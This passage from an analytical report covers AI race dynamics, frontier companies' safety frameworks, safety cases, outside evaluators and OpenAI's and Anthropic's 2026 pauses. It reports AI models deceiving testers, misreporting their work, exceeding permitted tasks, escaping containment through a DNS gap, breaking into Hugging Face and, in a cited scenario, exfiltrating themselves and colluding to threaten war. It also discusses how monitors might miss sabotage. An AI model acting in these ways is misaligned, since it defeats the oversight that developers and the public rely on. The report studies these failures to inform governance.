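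| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | Capability and luck | Can be far worse |

In all four models, the race has an end point, and the first developer to reach it gains a lasting advantage. If several developers can instead reach the same capability a few months apart without any of them gaining such an advantage, losing matters less than it does in the models, and developers have less reason to hurry.

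### How long the leads are

To judge how much a pause would improve a rival's chances, a developer has to estimate how far behind the rival is. Most recent estimates put China around half a year behind the United States. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It also estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said China is six to nine months behind.

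Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a similar gap of six to seven months between two particular models, citing the research group Epoch AI. It also cites a September estimate of three to six months for models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, and says the gap may grow to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and better defences against *distillation*, the training of one model on another's output. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports second-hand that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the American lead would be about 13 months without distillation.

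*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives a very different impression. It reports a performance gap of around 3%, the smallest on record. Heffernan mentions a 2.7% gap in March on a ranking based on people's preferences between pairs of answers, with the American model at 1,503 points and the Chinese one at 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, people would prefer the higher-ranked model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap in scores has little meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The two models could also be close in what users like and still be six months apart on harder work.

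Leads between American companies are harder to measure. Tom's Hardware gives Anthropic's best public model 65 points on one index and the best Chinese model 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, but points don't convert easily into months. A single release can also change the order. Companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use, as Anthropic does with Model 2, so a ranking of public models may not show which company is ahead.

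The number of rivals near the front matters, as well as how far behind the leader they are. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens in China. In the 2013 model, teams far behind the leader hardly affect its caution when everyone knows the rankings. Many Chinese companies six months behind therefore put less pressure on an American leader than one American rival a few weeks behind.

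In the worked example, suppose China is 6.5 months behind, with a standard deviation of two months, and an American rival is one month behind, with a standard deviation of one month. (The one-month lag and both standard deviations are invented.) If China were the only rival, the developer could pause for about three and a half months before the risk of losing outweighed the value of the test. With the American rival, it could pause for about a week. Domestic competitors therefore limit a company deciding alone more than China does, even though China gets most of the attention. A pause that all the American companies joined could last much longer.

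### Three companies a month apart

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race this close. At the start of 2027, OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by one month. DeepCent trails by more than six months until Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's model.

Competitive pressure affects both research and sales. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in streams of numbers that people cannot read, because this is more efficient. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable for longer and falls behind. All three release powerful models early to raise money, and NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software, which kills four patients. The model had detected the danger but did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws it and raises the share of its computing power used for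 safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain's share stays at 3%.

Competition also does some good. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned. When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Agent-4 makes the results unclear, but the President decides that a model more likely than not to be misaligned cannot keep running, and shuts Agent-4 down. He can do this because the country has another strong model.

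By then Agent-4 has let China steal a copy of itself, and it later spreads itself around the world. It joins forces with DeepCent's model, and the two threaten war. They settle for three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth, leaving the rest to humanity and Elara-3.

The scenario's author thinks competition has mixed effects. A closer race makes companies less willing to slow down, but early releases alert the public, and several companies produce a wider variety of models. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance of building an aligned model, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded and the same chance that at least one failed. More competitors would then help only if the aligned models could contain the misaligned ones. Aligned models have the advantages of truth and human support, while misaligned ones can break laws and act without waiting for permission.

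Events go well in the scenario partly because of its assumptions. Its author, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo found the chain of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

### Keeping the careful developer ahead

Some developers argue that they have to stay at the front because someone less careful would otherwise take their place. The worked example gives this some support: if the rival has a 20% chance of disaster, the test is not worth even a 3% risk of losing. The 2013 model supports it too, because a long lead lets the leader be safe. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

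The argument usually treats the rival's carelessness as fixed, but the leader can increase it by moving fast. In the earlier case where the rival wins 30% of the time, if going on at full speed leads the rival to accept a 10% chance of disaster instead of 5%, going on is worth 7 instead of 22. If pausing leaves the rival's risk at 5%, the pause is then worthwhile until the rival's chance of winning passes 54% instead of 35%.

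A lead also has to be used to slow down at some point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, and should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks the difficulty is largely psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested behind over the past year, yet commentators keep describing China as about to catch up. Unless someone specifies how large a lead is enough, "get ahead first" can justify continuing development however large the lead becomes.

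Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. The argument is much stronger when a company has said in advance what lead it would use and for what purpose.

### Winning with a misaligned model

Opponents reply that a country or company gains nothing by winning with an AI that does not serve it. Officials in the AI Futures scenario reason that if the United States races ahead of China with a misaligned model, neither country wins, because "the AI would win". Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat any army could also defeat its owner.

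This is true, so being first cannot be counted as a benefit regardless of the model's aims. But it does not settle whether to continue. In the worked example, a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, whoever causes it. If the rival is certain to continue and runs the same risk, that loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The developer then does better by continuing, even with a 50% chance of misalignment, because it is better off owning a loyal model than letting the rival own one.

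That grim conclusion depends on the developer having no influence over the risk. It fails if a test would reveal the problem in time, if the rival would also stop, if the rival might never succeed, or if the developer's model is clearly riskier than the rival's. If the rival's risk is 5%, for example, the developer should prefer to lose the race once its own risk exceeds 12%.

### The race to the top

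Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a different kind of competition, the "Race to the Top", in which companies push one another towards safer practice. One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure leads others to copy it. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

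He admits that while leading gives a company more influence over the others, it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

The blogger Zvi replies that this sets off two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the gains in practice justify the second race. He also points out that a company does not have to be in the lead for others to copy it. Amodei agrees, though he thinks a company that is behind has less influence. If so, the race to the top is a reason to be a respected competitor but a weaker reason to be the fastest.

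A safety practice that attracts good researchers or customers may speed up a company's development more than it slows it down, contrary to the assumption in the formal models that safety always slows development. If so, companies will adopt the practice without any agreement. A long pause may also impress recruits, but it directly gives competitors time to catch up or move ahead, so they have much less reason to copy it.

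Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, are a partial test of the race to the top. Anthropic committed to them and OpenAI followed, as one would expect in such a race. But Zvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation as well, rather than relying on competition alone.

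## Who decides inside an AI company, and by what rules

When a test suggests that a model is misaligned, the chief executive usually has to decide whether to stop development, and is also responsible for the company's revenue and its position against rivals. The leading companies have therefore written down in advance what they will test for and how they will respond, though they can change these rules themselves.

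### From a test result to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research (which OpenAI calls self-improvement). Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold could open up unprecedented ones.

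OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rates a model Critical if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, OpenAI produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress.

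Suppose that a new model may have reached one of OpenAI's thresholds. The decision then passes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, having fixed in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for closer study first, such as tests by outside experts.
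3. If the model has crossed it, staff report how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group recommends going ahead, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. Where necessary, the board itself can reverse the decision.

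The advisory group has expertise but little power of its own. The chief executive appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms, and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it has to know that a decision is coming to do so in time. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for an executive to ignore the group quietly.

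Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive shared the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trust therefore mainly controls who sits on the board and has much less say over any single model. Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to internal governance bodies.

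### When the safeguards fall short

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies' early policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Their policies have since diverged.

OpenAI kept the strictest wording. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The halt therefore depends on a standard that OpenAI has yet to write. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, when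 it appeared that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A company that sets the standard after it has built the model loses much of the benefit of deciding in advance.

Anthropic had pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the pledge in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and on roadmaps of planned safety work. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development.

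That is the argument about careless rivals from the worked example, and it has some force. But a company that is far ahead hardly needs a rule to make it pause, because it loses little by pausing then. The old pledge mattered most in a close race, and that is when the new version releases Anthropic from it. In a trust dilemma, a company that promises to stop only when it is winning also gives its rivals little reason to hold back.

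Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some work later in the year, so the newsletter Transformer overstated the change when it headed its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Employees can at least point to a written threshold, whereas Amodei's promise lets Anthropic continue as long as its chief executive believes AI can be built safely.

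The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company launches a model externally if the model has reached one of its "critical capability levels." The review must show how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in one of the three areas if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

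The reasoning works best for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a slightly less guarded OpenAI model adds little danger. The reasoning works badly for misalignment, because a rival's misaligned model does not make OpenAI's any less dangerous. If two companies each independently run a 5% risk of disaster, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is nearly 10%. The exception does not distinguish between the two kinds of danger, although the condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using it when the concern is misalignment.

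Anthropic's exception is broader than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic needs only to lack a significant lead, even if its rivals are behaving well, whereas OpenAI has to show that a rival has done something risky. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its own adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under all three texts, competitors' behaviour or position can weaken a company's safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to remain safer than the offending rival slows this weakening but does not prevent it, since a company only slightly safer than the worst one would still comply.

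### Training and internal use

A rule that applies only at release comes too late to stop a misaligned model from helping to build its successor. OpenAI's framework also covers agents that only the company's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. It requires safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Below the Critical level, however, OpenAI's rules tie misalignment checks more clearly to a model's hacking ability than to its role in AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyberattacks. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the only listed requirement is security, such as protection against theft of the weights. Elsewhere, OpenAI mentions a report on misalignment as a possible response when a High model can also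 act alone for long periods.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. But the process covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight, and OpenAI still judges what is acceptable. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its main policy. Zvi takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to, so legal reporting alone may not show outsiders how a company makes its decisions.

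After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its reviews to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and trains frontier models without live internet access. These measures improve on rules aimed mainly at release. But OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often it does.

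In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its more advanced thresholds in AI research. Anthropic's risk reports also cover models that the company uses only internally, such as Model 2.

### What a safety case looks like

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case does this with a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a company wants a new model to write training code for its successor:

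- **Claim:** Even if the model is misaligned, it is very unlikely to sabotage the successor.
- **Argument:** Sabotage would have to be in the code. A monitoring system checks all the code, and a person reviews anything it flags before the code runs. The model has no other way to reach the successor.
- **Evidence:** Testers trained a copy of the model to sabotage code, and the monitor flagged 97 of its 100 attempts. Reviewers recognised the flagged code as harmful. Security staff tried to reach the successor by other routes and failed.

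The numbers are invented, but OpenAI suggests tests of this kind in its framework. The format lets a critic see exactly where to object. For example, the testers' sabotage may have been cruder than anything the real model would attempt, which would make 97% too high. Or the model might be able to influence the successor through the training data it generates, a route the argument does not cover.

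The same monitor can support a strong or a weak case, depending on what the company does after an alarm. Suppose the monitor misses 3% of sabotage attempts. If the company withdraws the model the first time it catches one, sabotage has a 3% chance of succeeding, because the first attempt has to get through. If the company instead fixes each problem and keeps using the model, and the model makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, assuming that each attempt is equally hard to catch.

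### The objection from safety engineers

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and companies that make aircraft and other dangerous machinery now use them too. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work at a safety research centre in York, object that AI researchers have adopted the name without most of the method.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In safety engineering, a case begins when design begins and continues until the system is retired. Engineers identify hazards, change the design to reduce them and record why the changes should work. AI safety cases have mostly been about whether to release a finished model, and have relied on tests finding nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into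 it are only part of the case. For an AI model, the equivalent would include changing the training data or methods to prevent a danger from arising.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork to justify a decision the company has already made. They find published AI examples in which researchers attach evidence to a claim without the argument that should connect them. They object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, because a danger that arises in one stage may show up only in another.

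The criticism of timing is persuasive, since a misaligned model can pass a test if it recognises it as one. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engineers know how metal fails and can argue from the design, whereas nobody can yet predict a model's aims from how a company trained it. Starting earlier would still help a developer avoid known causes of bad behaviour, such as impossible tasks that reward cheating. It would not let the developer predict the model's aims, so an AI safety case will have to rely more heavily on tests and monitoring than an aircraft safety case does.

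### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power.

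The proposed safeguards follow closely from what went wrong at Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would:

- clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them;
- track how often models recognise tests, and block a run that passes a set limit;
- keep a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it;
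- use the model itself, at intermediate stages of training, to look for ways out of its isolated environment;
- store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

The proposal would also change who can stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, describes a review by several senior people, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each would have a veto. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so this would be a large shift of power away from the chief executive, at least for training. Senior staff in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also track where they had used a model's output, such as in other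 models' training data, so they could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned.

Vetoes make it harder to continue when decision-makers disagree. In *AI 2027*, four of the ten committee members wanted to stop using Agent-4 but were outvoted. With a veto, any one of them could have stopped its use. However, people with vetoes may not be independent, and OpenAI's reviewers would work for the chief executive. Automatic pauses avoid this weakness because development stops unless someone acts to continue it.

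The York researchers wrote before OpenAI published its proposal, but some of their criticism still applies to it. OpenAI would start the case during training and make particular managers responsible, as safety engineers recommend. But the guidelines cover only RL, not internal or external deployment. A model trained safely in isolation may behave differently once employees connect it to the company's systems, so OpenAI would need to link this case to the cases for later stages.

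### Embedded evaluators

Every reviewer in the procedures so far works for the company or sits on its board. Embedded evaluators are supposed to be reviewers who do neither. In September, Amodei promised them employee-like access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

METR has the fullest access so far. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the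 lowest level of access investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish.

The independence of some evaluators is doubtful. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A firm that profits from selling a company's models has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

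OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against OpenAI covertly, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
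| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accepts that these are useful investigations by credible groups. Apollo will check whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. A safety case for internal use would need answers to all four questions.

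But the evaluators have far less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and does not mention Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised. Thezvi reports that all three see the new terms as a retreat. The three worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know what outside investigators need, though they also have a grievance over their dismissal.

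An evaluator who disagrees with the company can usually say so in public, but the terms the two companies have announced give no evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Publicity can be powerful, but it works slowly, and a report that appears months after a training run cannot prevent a misaligned model from influencing its successor in the meantime. Evaluators would have more effect if the board, which can reverse a decision, received their findings before the company acted.

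### What investors want

Investors can influence all of these decisions without taking part in them. A pause delays products that would bring in revenue, and a company that needs investors' money for computing power cannot ignore them. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, so its executives now see investors' reactions within minutes.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This shows that a short delay need not frighten investors, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what they want. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price. A pause long enough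 for rivals to take Anthropic's customers would be a much harder test of investors' tolerance.

A stock listing also helps outsiders, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose things it might otherwise keep private. Anthropic, for example, told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research.

Anthropic has two protections against pressure from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety but does little to force them to, since under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers stronger protection, because trustees who own no shares can choose directors who would support a costly pause. Those directors would still need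 to learn about the danger in time, and much of what they know comes from the executives they oversee.

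## Pauses, restarts and cancelled releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed parts of their work in 2026. In each case in the table, the company itself decided what to stop and when it could safely resume.

| Company and month | What prompted it | What stopped | Condition for resuming | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Break-in at Hugging Face; signs that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Safer training environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
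| OpenAI, August | The same | The largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements in place | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Deception and overstepping in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None, since OpenAI dropped this version | Permanent |
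| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Better detection | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, from November | Completion of any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make later models more capable | None beyond the wait | 14 days |

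### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The first test results for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, then gave the company a second reason to slow down in August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

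By then OpenAI had already restricted its research. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models on its research machines in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again through a more limited route, then decided job by job what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes two larger measures, a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models meant for release and a hold on the largest RL run the company had planned. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to find out whether the new safeguards worked.

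OpenAI used some of the time to widen its monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and frontier RL runs and left some other tool use unmonitored. In the new system, detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

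That rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on when a model may be attacking something. But an agent could still have about an hour to act, and at least 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour. By late September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI had upgraded its software to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes.

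OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. It also says securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August because OpenAI had not moved them to the more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the largest RL run restarted on 28 August while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. In the same announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. It could do both at once because it had started work on the safeguards its framework requires for a Critical model as soon as it suspected the rating, which was better than waiting for certainty. But OpenAI wrote the standard, built the safeguards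 and judged that they met it, all within 25 days of its first warning.

Part of its evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises its agents had been working on in July, and left surrounding security systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

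The fall from 56% to zero probably reflects a real improvement in this kind of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of any broader improvement. OpenAI had focused its alignment training on respecting security restrictions and staying within scope, so a good result on a test of exactly those things was unsurprising. A capable model might also recognise the scenario as a test, because it was modelled on a famous incident.

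### The halt in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The model used the gap to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided not to train that model further. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

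This halt went further than the one in August because it also covered internal use. A company that pauses only RL training can still have its best models write code and run experiments for the next generation. For 11 days, OpenAI's most capable models could not use tools for that work, though less capable models still could.

Asking a chatbot a question did no obvious damage, but the escape undermined OpenAI's assurances. In August, the company had said that it designed its new controls so that compromising a single job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet, yet one configuration error allowed limited access.

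During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these weaknesses let agents escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. Agents also found ways to send messages across barriers meant to keep them apart.

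After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed many of the connections through which a model might get online, but kept some for collecting measurements, storing logs and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as finding vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". Most of them were presumably there when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August. OpenAI evidently missed them under its August requirements, which it considered strict enough to justify the restart.

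The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The agents found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used on the web. Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

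### Restarting without the internet

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It now trains frontier models without any internet access and intends to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate. The company attributes this policy to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It therefore restarted because it had more confidence in the barriers around its models, though it acknowledged that it could not yet trust unreleased models with internet access.

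In the statement carried by The Tribune, OpenAI said the tests had revealed no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a route that takes skill to use, or one that a monitor would notice only after an agent was already online. The result also depends on the agents that did the testing, because if one found a weakness and did not report it, OpenAI's records might look the same as if none had found it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by planting known flaws and checking whether the agents reported them.

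OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. The delay was twice as long as the pause itself, and during it people who followed the company's announcements had good reason to think training was still paused. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, as part of a review that began after the Hugging Face attack.

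OpenAI could have announced the restart date without describing any flaw, so getting vulnerable software repaired did not require the three-week delay in announcing it. The delay matters because a public pause puts pressure on competitors and encourages governments to trust the company only while people know whether the pause is still in force.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

While the September halt was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of Astra, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its tool for programmers. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor,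 in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without asking first.

This is the clearest example in the table of a company acting on test evidence that a particular model did not serve people as intended. OpenAI cited test results for the decision, not a break-in or a government order, although Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable. The decision also put OpenAI at a visible disadvantage, because it was about to hold its annual developer conference and Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other respects. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI had largely cured it of "laziness", the habit of leaving work unfinished.

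Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done, and that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users. The release standard does not show what standard OpenAI applies inside the company, where the same faults could matter more. A researcher who relies on the model's account of an experiment may carry an error into the next model, while a customer whose assistant misreports a task may lose an afternoon's work.

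OpenAI cancelled the release but plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with RL for later versions of GPT-6. This makes sense if the faults came from the last stage of training, because the company can then repeat that stage without paying for pretraining again. But further training could teach the model to pass the tests that revealed the faults. To tell an honest model from one that had learned to pass those tests, OpenAI would need other tests that it had kept entirely out of the new training.

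The regression also means that a developer can't assume good behaviour will carry over from one version to the next, even within one family of models. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model at the start of September, and by the end of the month the next version had failed on scope and honesty.

### What METR and Redwood found

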